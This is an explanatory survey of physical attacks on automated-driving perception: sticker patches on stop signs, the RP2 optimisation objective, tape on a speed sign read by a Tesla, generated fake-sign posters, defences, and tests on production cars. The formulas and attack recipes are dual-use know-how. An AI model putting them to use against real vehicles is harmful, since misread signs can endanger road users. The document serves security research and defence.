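# Physical attacks on driving perception: sign stickers, road markings, phantom images and lidar spoofing

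## How an automated car perceives the road and how its operating conditions are described

Driver-assistance and self-driving systems steer, brake and read signs using measurements from cameras, lidars and radars. Physical attacks corrupt those measurements from outside the car, without changing its software. An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign, paint marks on the road, project a picture of a pedestrian onto the tarmac or fire laser light at a sensor to make the software compute a wrong answer. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones.

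How much a misread sign matters depends partly on whether a person or the system is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the industry's usual scale, which has six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. Automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches the road and corrects mistakes. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so it doesn't need a person to take over, but it works only under stated conditions. A Level 5 system works without those conditions. The level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a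 motorway and at Level 0 in the next village.

Most driving assistants that private buyers can get today are Level 2. New ones are still arriving, such as MB.Drive Assist Pro, a point-to-point assistant that Mercedes-Benz is opening to early access in selected Californian cities in December 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). A camera behind the windscreen is the sensor these cars most consistently share. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen have windscreen cameras that read traffic signs. These cars often have radar too, which Zhang and colleagues say is used for functions including blind-spot detection, emergency braking and lane-change assistance. Few private cars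 have lidar, but the number is growing.

A Level 4 robotaxi carries far more sensors. The current system of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, with overlapping fields of view that reach up to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). The previous generation had more cameras and lidars, 29 and 5 by Electrek's count. When rain or dirt limits a camera's view, the system relies on lidar and radar, according to Waymo (2026).

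A camera records how bright the incoming light is at each pixel in a few colour bands. The image captures print, colour and texture well but contains no distances, so software has to estimate them from apparent size, position in the image, motion or a second camera. A flat picture of a pedestrian can therefore produce much the same pixels as a real pedestrian. A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time each echo takes to return. Many thousands of these measurements make up a "point cloud", a three-dimensional representation of the surroundings that shows shape and position very well but print very badly. The measurements are correct only if each pulse the lidar receives is an echo of one it sent, a condition that an attacker can violate. Radar works similarly with radio waves, giving coarser shapes but measuring speed directly.

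### One stop sign, from lens to brake

A common rate for a car's camera is twenty images a second. At that rate, a car approaching a stop sign at 25 miles per hour takes a little more than fifty pictures of the sign over the last 30 metres.

Each picture goes to a detector, a neural network trained on photographs in which people had marked the objects. The detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The two main kinds of detector are one-stage models such as YOLO, which go from image to boxes in a single pass, and two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify them. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Most attacks on signs use a pattern that pushes the sign's score below this threshold, so the rest of the car treats the picture as having no sign in it.

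The car rarely relies on a single image, because a tracker links the detection boxes from successive images into one object with a position and a history. Tracking keeps an object when it goes undetected for a frame or two, and many trackers also ignore a detection that appears only once. A tracker's memory typically lasts three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues also found production cars with a design they call spatial memorisation, in which the car remembers a detected sign until it has driven past the sign's position, however long that takes.

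Sensor fusion then combines the camera's objects with those from lidar and radar, and with the map if the car has one. Many attacks on obstacle detection should fail at this stage, because if the camera misses a parked lorry, the lidar still detects it. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the compromise of a single sensor can mislead the modules that make decisions, but whether it does depends on how the fusion software weighs the sensors against each other. Fusion gives less protection when the target is a stop sign, because lidar can detect a flat plate on a post but can hardly confirm what is printed on it. A map that already contains the sign is a more useful check, and Zhang and colleagues list the absence of map data among the conditions under which a misread sign goes on to affect the driving.

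Once the car has estimated its surroundings, a prediction module forecasts where moving road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner combines these estimates and forecasts with the route to produce a path and a speed profile, which in this example end at the stop line. The controller converts them into steering angle and braking force, and the car stops. If the detector had missed the stop sign and neither the tracker's memory nor a map had restored it, the planner would have produced a smooth path through the junction without a stop.

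In many Level 2 cars, the sign recognition system only shows an icon on the dashboard, and the driver does the braking. A successful attack then removes the icon, which matters mainly if the driver has come to rely on it instead of watching the road. Some assistants do react to signs by themselves, and Wang and colleagues give Tesla's as an example. A robotaxi has no supervising driver. A remote employee may advise the car when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but a missed sign does not trigger a request for help because the car has not detected a problem.

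Some automated cars use a single network instead of these separate stages. This design, called end-to-end driving, turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Zhang and colleagues leave such designs out of their survey, so their account of how errors pass from one stage to the next applies to modular systems.

### The operational design domain

A Level 4 system should work only under the conditions its maker states, which engineers call its operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's examples include a feature for slow traffic on motorways with good lane markings and fair weather, and a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each condition, such as rainfall, illumination or lane width, is an ODD attribute. Lower-level systems have ODDs too. For example, a Level 1 cruise control may be meant only for motorways.

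The boundary of an operating domain is less sharp in practice than on paper. One of SAE's examples is a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines and meets a stretch where they are obscured. The system can briefly rely on other sensors, a digital map or the vehicle ahead, but if the lines stay obscured, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. The system therefore has to check some of its operating conditions as it drives, and it can check only those that its makers specified and gave it the means to measure.

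ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is the international standard for describing an automated car's operating conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) summarises its three categories as scenery (fixed things such as roads, bridges and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather and the state of the atmosphere) and dynamic elements (everything that moves). Regulators take a similar approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. The draft that went to the vote asked manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law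 firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A junction can meet all the conditions described in this way even when there is a patch on its stop sign.

### The vocabulary of attacks

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the term adversarial example for an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but that an attacker has modified so that a model gives the answer the attacker wants. The earliest examples made small changes across the pixels of a stored photograph. On a road, the attacker has no access to the pixels and has to change the scene instead. Attackers usually do this with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern optimised to make a perception model give a wrong output. The pattern stays fixed while the car moves, so it has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light, which is much harder than causing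 an error on one photograph.

A phantom is a projected, displayed or flat image that a perception system takes for a real object or sign. It needs no optimisation, and a human passer-by would recognise what it depicts. With a phantom pedestrian, the detector correctly identifies what the image shows, but the system wrongly concludes that a pedestrian is standing there. Spoofing sends a false signal directly to the sensor, in the form the sensor is designed to measure. In lidar spoofing, the attacker sends light into a lidar, or redirects the lidar's own light, so that it measures false distances. An injection attack adds a nonexistent object to the measurements, and a removal attack makes a real one disappear from them. For camera systems, researchers distinguish hiding attacks, which stop the system from detecting a real sign or object, from appearing attacks, which make it detect one that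 does not exist.

Physical attacks differ from software intrusion, in which an intruder gets into the car's computers or network and changes code, settings or messages. NIST likewise separates attacks on a model's inputs from conventional cyber-attacks on the platform that runs the model. The distinction matters in practice because the usual protections against intruders, such as signed software, encrypted links and access control, do not prevent errors caused by what the camera captures. After a physical attack, an investigator would find intact software and correctly working hardware, and possibly a sticker at the scene.

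Attacks differ in how much the attacker has to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target, including the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most feed it inputs and observe the results. Grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST reasonably defends white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case, but the models in production cars are closed to outsiders, and white-box results do not automatically apply to them.

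An attacker who has never seen a car's detection model can build a pattern against a public model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the car's model. This is called transfer. It is plausible because different detectors learn from similar pictures and tend to share some weaknesses, but only tests on real cars can show how often it happens on them.

Such tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of frames or trials in which the attack has its intended effect. The rate depends heavily on what the researchers count. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a sign, with the approach divided into two equal stretches. If an attack fails in every frame of the first stretch and succeeds in every frame of the second, its success rate averaged over frames is 50%. The result for the whole car is different if it has spatial memorisation, meaning that it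 keeps detected signs in memory. A hiding attack then succeeds 0% of the time, because the car has already detected the real sign in the first stretch. An appearing attack succeeds 100% of the time, because the false sign enters the memory in the second stretch and stays there. Model-level success means fooling one perception model in single frames, while system-level success means changing what the whole car displays or does. A 50% success rate at the model level can accompany any rate at the system level, so readers need to know which frames, trials or manoeuvres a success rate counts before they can interpret it.

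Experiments on these attacks raise two questions. The first is what the attacks show about inputs that descriptions of weather, lighting and road type do not capture, since a car can misread a sign even in daylight and dry weather on the kind of road it was designed for. The second is how realistic the attacks are on public roads, where the attacker rarely knows the perception model, the car is moving, and a driver, a map or a second sensor may catch the error.

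## Stickers and printed patches on traffic signs

A traffic sign is an easy target for a physical attack because it is flat, stands still, and is often read by a camera alone. Since 2017, researchers have printed patterns that make neural networks mistake a stop sign for another sign, miss it, or detect one where there is none. Drivers can see all the patterns in this section, unlike the infrared and retroreflective ones that other researchers have tried.

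### Computing a patch

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters until it gives the right answers on a set of photographs. In a patch attack, the parameters stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the picture until the network gives a wrong answer. A white-box attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter, darker or redder would help, changes all the pixels a little in the useful direction, and repeats this many times.

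Much later work builds on the version of this method that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. They start from a single photograph and minimise

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y)

Here x is the photograph, δ is the change to it, f is the network, and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". J is the loss, which falls as the network's answer approaches y. The term ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size counts.

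The result works on that one photograph. On a road, the attacker doesn't know which pictures the camera will take, cannot print on the sky behind the sign, and has to use a real printer. The full objective accounts for all three limits:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y ) ]

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the picture. Multiplying δ by M limits the changes to the part of the sign where the attacker can put stickers. The mask also sets the outline of the stickers, and Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs to look like graffiti. They found that the position of the mask affects how well the attack works, which suggests that a classifier relies on some parts of a sign more than others.

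E is an average over many pictures xᵢ of the same sign. The pictures are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and synthetic variants with altered cropping, brightness or geometry. The same pattern δ is used for every picture, and the function Tᵢ turns and scales it to match the sign in picture i, as if it were a sticker fixed to the metal. A pattern that fools the network only at ten metres has a poor average, so the optimisation moves away from it. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the same idea at about the same time under the name Expectation Over Transformation, and used it to make three-dimensional objects that fool classifiers from many viewpoints.

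The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far a pattern's colours are from those the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every printable colour. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one difference is zero, so the product is zero. If the colour is far from anything printable, the product is large. The score is the sum of these products, so minimising it steers the pattern towards colours the printer can reproduce.

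### Results on two academic classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two sign classifiers they had built. One sorts images into 17 types of American sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The other, trained on a German collection with American stop signs swapped in, reached 95.7%.

In the stationary test they photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same position and gave the altered sign the label they had chosen. A poster covering the whole sign made the first classifier answer "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 positions, and so did a set of black and white stickers. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked in 10 of 15, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer. Some successes were narrow, such as one with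 the black and white stickers where the classifier's confidence was 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". Similar stickers made the second classifier answer "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 positions.

For the drive-by test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car approaching on a straight road at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. The poster attack succeeded in 100% of these frames and the sticker attack in 84.8%. Against the second classifier, the sticker attack succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

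These high rates come from a white-box attack on small research models. The researchers also cropped the sign out of every picture by hand before classifying it, which a car cannot do. With looser, random crops, the stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, though the label was still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

### The objection from distance, angle and detectors

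Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that physical patterns of this kind would hardly matter to a moving car. They used three standard methods to alter images of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate full-sized signs several metres away. At 0.5 metres, the most effective pattern cut YOLO's detection rate from 65% on clean prints to 29%. At 1.5 metres, it had almost no effect, with rates of 28% on clean prints and 27% on altered ones. They explained that the camera cannot resolve the pattern's fine detail from farther away, so a car would misread the sign only within a narrow range of distances and would get most of its frames right.

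The experiment had two weaknesses. YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at the longer distance, which left few detections for a pattern to disrupt. More importantly, none of the three methods averaged over views, so the patterns weren't designed to work at more than one distance.

Averaging answered Lu and colleagues' objection about distance for classifiers, but they had also raised one about detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues attributed this mainly to cropping. A classifier that receives a cropped image of the sign, rescaled to 32 by 32 pixels, always has the sign at the same size and in the same place, which removes most of the effect of distance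 and angle. A detector has to find the sign first, its boxes are never quite accurate, and it also uses pixels around the sign. An adversarial pattern would have to work despite all of this. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that they were immune.

They were right about the evidence at the time, but two months later the same group published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), with patterns that fooled detectors. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) then attacked Faster R-CNN, which can still detect a sign if it classifies just one of many overlapping regions correctly. They averaged the loss over all the proposed regions as well as over views, and they changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters. In photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of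 up to 60 degrees, their stronger pattern made the detector label the stop sign a person in 87% of cases. It also fooled the detector in videos from a moving car.

RP2's inventors replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The YOLO v2 detector produces 1,805 candidate boxes for every picture, five for each cell of a 19 by 19 grid. The new loss is the highest stop-sign probability in any of these boxes, and pushing it below the detector's threshold hides the sign. The team also varied the sign's position and size during the calculation, because a sign moves across the grid as the car approaches. The rates below are shares of video frames in which the detector failed to find the stop sign.

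| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Stickers | 85% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer from YOLO v2) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results refute the objection about detectors, but a weaker version of the objection about distance still holds. The attacks worked up to 30 feet (about nine metres), and the team left tests with moving vehicles to later work. A car at 25 mph covers that distance in less than a second, and it should already be braking by that point for a sign it detected earlier. The drop from 85.9% to 40.2% on Faster R-CNN outdoors also shows how much an attacker can lose by not knowing the model.

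### Tape on a speed limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a report by the security company McAfee, extended sticker attacks to the driver-assistance cameras of production cars. The researchers first computed stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign as 45. They then tried stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The car displayed 85 mph, and it still did after the researchers had removed everything but a short strip of black tape on the digit 3.

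The misreading could change the car's speed as well as its display. On these models, a driver who double-tapped the cruise control lever set the target speed to the limit the car had read. With the taped sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph and the driver braked. *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) reports that the test stopped at 50 mph. It also notes that the cruise control follows the vehicle in front, so a false limit would not have driven the car into stationary traffic.

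McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's then-latest camera, and the tape did not fool it, though McAfee calls this testing very limited. The newest Teslas of that time no longer used Mobileye and did not appear to read speed limit signs. Tesla's driver assistants have since begun to react to signs, so the 2020 result is weak evidence about the current ones. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable camera. Audi, Mazda and Nissan had also used the EyeQ3, and he found no evidence that anyone had repeated the test on their cars.

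Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. The reply has some force. Tape that lengthens a stroke of a 3 makes it look more like an 8, so the error is easy to understand. But black and white bars on a stop sign look nothing like the number 45, and only the classifier's parameters can explain that error.

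An attacker can change the shape of a digit without access to any model, and the edit may work on any system that reads digits by shape. But signs suffer this kind of damage anyway, so carmakers can train on examples of it or compare the reading with the limit on a map. A computed pattern depends on the model used to compute it and may stop working after a software update, but the driver can still read the sign and has no reason to suspect that the car has misread it.

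This weakens McAfee's test as evidence for computed patterns. The stickers that fooled the webcam classifier worked on the Teslas almost at once, but a single strip of tape had the same effect. The cameras may have been responding to a distorted digit rather than to the computed pattern.

### Image generators and patches built to transfer

Patterns computed on one model tend to work poorly on others. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) extended patch attacks to YOLO v3, with hiding attacks on stop signs and other objects, and appearing attacks that produced false stop signs, people and traffic lights. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted the 2018 pattern for false stop signs into 1,000 digital scenes. YOLO v3, the model it was computed on, reported a stop sign in 98.6% of the scenes,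 while seven other detectors did so in 0.5% to 20.4%.

Ma and colleagues make their own appearing attacks with a text-to-image diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture matching a written description. They adjust the starting noise and part of the text input, rather than the pixels directly, until a detector reports the desired sign. A second loss keeps the picture close to a description that omits the features that would give the sign away, so a painted ghost might replace the word "STOP". The result is a coherent picture without the coloured static of older patches.

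They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The success rate for the false stop sign was highest in sunshine, at 85.4%, and fell to 47.8% at night, while the rate for a false 5 km/h limit stayed above 96% in all three conditions. The patterns, calculated using YOLO v5, also worked on other detectors. In daylight, the stop sign's success rate ranged from 64% on YOLO v4 to 100% on Faster R-CNN. Two production cars also displayed false signs.

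Ma and colleagues say it is not settled why these pictures transfer so well, but one of their experiments offers a clue. They generated stop-sign pictures with one feature missing at a time and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. Without the lettering, only 19% of people still saw a stop sign, but the detector reported one in 82% of images. Without the octagonal shape, the detector's rate fell to 62%. Detectors trained on similar photographs probably all learned that a stop sign is red and octagonal, so a picture that keeps those features can fool many of them. If so, this attack, like the tape, exploits a rough but understandable idea of what a sign looks like much more than the quirks of one network.

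The disguise is far from perfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the picture for a real sign, and 41% thought they were likely to come across it in daily life, compared with 12% to 18% for older patches without lettering.

Another way to make a patch transfer between detectors is to compute it against several at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimise a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each model during optimisation so that neither dominates. They then test the patch on SSD, which they did not use to compute it. They measure mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds, places and labels objects. SSD scored 56.9 with a plain grey patch on the objects and 32.1 with the computed one. The best earlier patch in their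 comparison reduced the score to 37.5. The improvement is moderate, and they measured it on general objects in digital images, not specifically on traffic signs. For printed patches, they show example pictures but give no success rates.

### Defences and the attackers they leave out

Many defences against patches also make detectors worse at recognising genuine signs. When Ma and colleagues tested existing defences on their posters, NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but left the attack's success rate at 83%. Two defences from 2026 aim to avoid harming the detection of genuine signs.

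In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) use written descriptions of signs to help train a sign classifier. A vision-language model, which can process both pictures and text, writes a short description of each type of sign, covering features such as its shape, colours, border and number. A second model converts the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers, with similar meanings placed close together. During training, the classifier has to match each picture to the description of the correct sign as well as to its label. The finished classifier runs without the language models, so it is as fast as one trained without them. Training uses no attacked images, and accuracy on clean signs rose in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset.

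For the physical test, the team put a printed RP2 patch on a real 35 mph sign, photographed it from four distances and gave each photograph to four networks. The networks got 6 of the 16 answers right with ordinary training and 12 with the new method. This is a very small sample, and the farthest photograph was taken from less than five metres away. On the two large sets of digital images, the gain against RP2 patches was only 1.9 to 7.9 percentage points, which is probably closer to the method's real effect. The networks are also classifiers that work on pictures consisting mostly of sign, so Lu and colleagues' earlier point that a car needs a detector applies here too.

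The larger gap is that the team computed its attacks against two fixed classifiers and never against the networks it was defending. It leaves attackers with direct access to those networks to future work. After training, the defended network is an ordinary classifier, so an attacker with a copy can substitute it for f in the RP2 objective and compute a new patch. Nobody has yet reported how well the 12 out of 16 result would hold up against such patches.

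*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a system that runs two models on every picture, an object detector and a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. The system measures how many of the detector's boxes match these outlines in both position and label. A pattern computed against one model usually affects the other differently, so agreement drops and the system raises an alert. In tests on 1,000 driving images with digital noise across the whole picture, the best pair of models separated attacked from clean images with a score of 99.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

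Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested an attacker who knows about the defence by adding a term to the attack that pushes the two models towards the same wrong answer. The models' average agreement, which was 0.91 on clean images and about 0.1 under a simple attack, rose to 0.52, and the separation score fell to 95%. They tested this adaptive attack only digitally. On the road they used one printed stop sign, made with the ShapeShifter method to fool the detector alone. The detector missed it at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system logged an alert without passing it on to the driving software.

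The agreement score also covers the whole image, so a small attack could barely change it. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects, and a sticker makes the detector miss one stop sign. By the paper's formula, agreement falls only from 1 to about 0.97, still above the average for clean images. The digital attacks in the main test were much easier to catch because they disrupted many objects at once. An attacker who hides a single sign on a busy street, or hides it from both models, might not trigger an alert.

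Neither team tested an edit like McAfee's tape, and both defences could miss it. The two Qualcomm models would probably both detect a speed limit sign in the right place. A classifier trained to match signs with descriptions of their numbers might match a 3 that looks like an 8 with the wrong description.

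## How sign attacks perform on production cars

Almost all the attacks described so far targeted networks that researchers could run on their own computers. With a production car, a tester sees only what the car displays or does. Until recently, studies of production cars covered only one or two car models each, as in McAfee's test with tape, and some teams did not say which car they had used. Wang and colleagues ran the first large comparison across leading brands to find out whether published attacks work on today's cars in general.

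### Three published attacks on four cars

The team tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. It estimates that they account for at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Its publications list five models, one of them a decoy, so that readers cannot tell which car produced which result. The team reported its findings to the manufacturers.

The tests covered only hiding attacks. The team chose the three that had already transferred to unseen models in physical tests, since these had the best chance against a closed system. One was RP2, the method behind the stickers and posters of 2017. Another came from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the third from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had reported success on a production car. The team computed each attack against two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a STOP sign and a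 25 mph speed limit sign, which gave six patterns per sign.

The team then drove towards the altered sign three times for each combination of car, sign and pattern, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun. The attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign correctly. The team tested 30 of the 48 possible combinations of four cars, two signs and six patterns, because the cars differ in which signs they read.

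The car displayed the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and never in the other two. The average attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes hid the STOP sign from the same car, and no pattern hid the 25 mph sign from any car.

The two averages are not directly comparable. The RP2 study, for example, measured success per video frame, while Wang and colleagues measured it per drive, during which a car has many chances to detect the sign. The 6.67% is also the success rate for an attacker who picks a car and a pattern at random. An attacker who knew the vulnerable car and the pattern that fooled it would do much better, since that pattern worked in all three runs.

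The result for any single combination is also uncertain because each had only three runs. An attack that works on 60% of drives would still fail all three about 6% of the time. The overall pattern is much more certain. The attacks failed in all 84 runs across the 28 combinations, which would be nearly impossible if these attacks usually worked.

UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, presented the study as showing that sticker attacks are cheap and easy. In the press release, lead author Ningfei Wang says that free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer are all someone would need to defeat sign recognition in autonomous vehicles. Those tools are enough to make the stickers, but 28 of the 30 combinations failed on the cars. The release also mentions self-driving vehicles and unintended braking and speeding, whereas the team tested consumer cars and recorded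 what they displayed.

### A sign remembered for a minute

To find out why the cars did so much better than the academic models, the team then showed each car a STOP sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory, long after an ordinary tracker would have dropped it. These three cars have spatial memorisation, and they had stored the sign's type and position.

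Memorising detected signs is sensible for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a STOP sign just as the car gets close, and the car still has to stop. Memorisation also makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Wang told UC Irvine that it makes spoofing a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected".

### From single frames to a whole approach

A success rate averaged over frames doesn't account for this memory, so Wang and colleagues designed metrics that do. Suppose a car covers the last d metres before a sign at speed v, and has to detect the sign for at least t seconds before it memorises it. The approach then divides into n = d / (v·t) segments, each of which gives the car one opportunity to memorise the sign. Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate against the detector in segment i. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, and an appearing attack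 has to succeed in at least one. If the segments are independent of each other, the chances for the whole approach are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

If an approach has ten segments and a hiding attack works 90% of the time in each, the chance that it works in all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time in each segment has the same 35% chance of failing in all ten, so it succeeds at least once on about 65% of approaches. To succeed on 90% of approaches, the hiding attack would need a success rate of about 99% in every segment, and the appearing attack about 21%.

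When the team recalculated earlier results in this way, the success rate of white-box hiding attacks fell from about 56% at the model level to about 7%. Hiding attacks transferred to other models reached about 13%. Some design refinements that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added only about one.

These calculations depend on how the segments relate to each other, and the worked example makes the simplest assumption, that they are independent. On a real road, though, all the segments involve the same pattern, the same detector and nearly the same light. *The missing link* (2021), a proposal for arguing that a perception component is safe, says that when a car misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle in several frames, the errors can count as independent if rain caused them, but not if the cause is how the vehicle's surface reflects light, because that problem recurs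 in every frame. An adversarial patch is also a property of a surface, so its successes and failures probably come in runs.

When the segments of an approach tend to succeed or fail together, hiding attacks succeed more often over the whole approach than they would if the segments were independent, and appearing attacks succeed less often. In the extreme case, all ten segments succeed or fail together, and the rate for the whole approach equals the rate for one segment. Differences between segments have the opposite effect. For example, a hiding attack that always works in nine segments and never in the tenth always fails over the whole approach.

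| Behaviour of the ten segments | Hiding attack averaging 90% | Appearing attack averaging 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, independent | 35% | 65% |
| Equal rates, all succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |
| Nine segments always alike, one always the opposite | 0% | 100% |

The timing of detections matters even for cars without long memories. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated an automated car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then stopped improving. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

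The number of segments also depends on speed. An approach with ten segments at 25 mph has fifty at 5 mph, because the car takes five times as long to cover the same distance. If the segments were independent, the hiding attack's 35% success rate would fall to about 0.5%. The real drop must be smaller, because at 5 mph the camera captures almost the same image in neighbouring segments. But slow driving still gives the car more chances to detect the sign, so the rooftop test was probably harder for hiding attacks than a normal approach would be.

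The metrics also count late and early detections the same way. A car at 25 mph needs about nine metres to stop even under hard braking. If a patch hides a STOP sign until the car is five metres away, the attack counts as a failure, even though the car can no longer stop at the line. Late detections also matter for appearing attacks. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the car detected the older false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* only at short range, and it did not stop for it in any of ten runs. For a car that brakes by itself, the metrics would need to count only the segments in which a detection can still change the manoeuvre.

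### What memorisation leaves unexplained

In tests by Wang and colleagues, no pattern fooled the one car without spatial memorisation, and the only car that missed the STOP sign was one that memorises signs. Memorisation therefore can't explain the differences between the cars, though Wang and colleagues suggest it may be one major factor behind the low success rates on production cars.

To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, a pattern has to suppress almost every detection during the whole approach. Two different patterns did so three times each. If each approach had ten independent segments and a pattern had a 90% chance of working in each, six successes in a row would happen about 0.2% of the time, so the patterns must have worked almost perfectly against that car's detector. The team concludes that some commercial systems can be much more vulnerable to transferred attacks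 than academic models are.

The differences therefore most likely come from the detectors. Patterns often transfer poorly between detectors, with or without memorisation, as the false stop sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* did in the digital tests by Ma and colleagues. A car whose detector resembles the surrogate may share its weaknesses, while a car with a different detector may resist the pattern even without memorisation. Camera resolution and training data could also matter. Maps probably did not, since they would not include a temporary sign on a car-park roof.

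Because only one of the tested cars doesn't memorise signs, the test cannot measure how much memorisation helps. Memorisation could be protecting some of the other cars even if it did not protect all of them. To separate its effect from the detector's own performance, researchers would need the detector's output for each frame, which production cars do not normally reveal.

The prediction about appearing attacks has more support, though the support is indirect. Ma and colleagues drove two production cars from leading brands past their posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back watched the displays. The posters stood either in front of the car or off to the side. One car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" sign, and the overall success rate was 97%. Between runs, the team moved the car away from the site to clear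 the previous detection from its memory.

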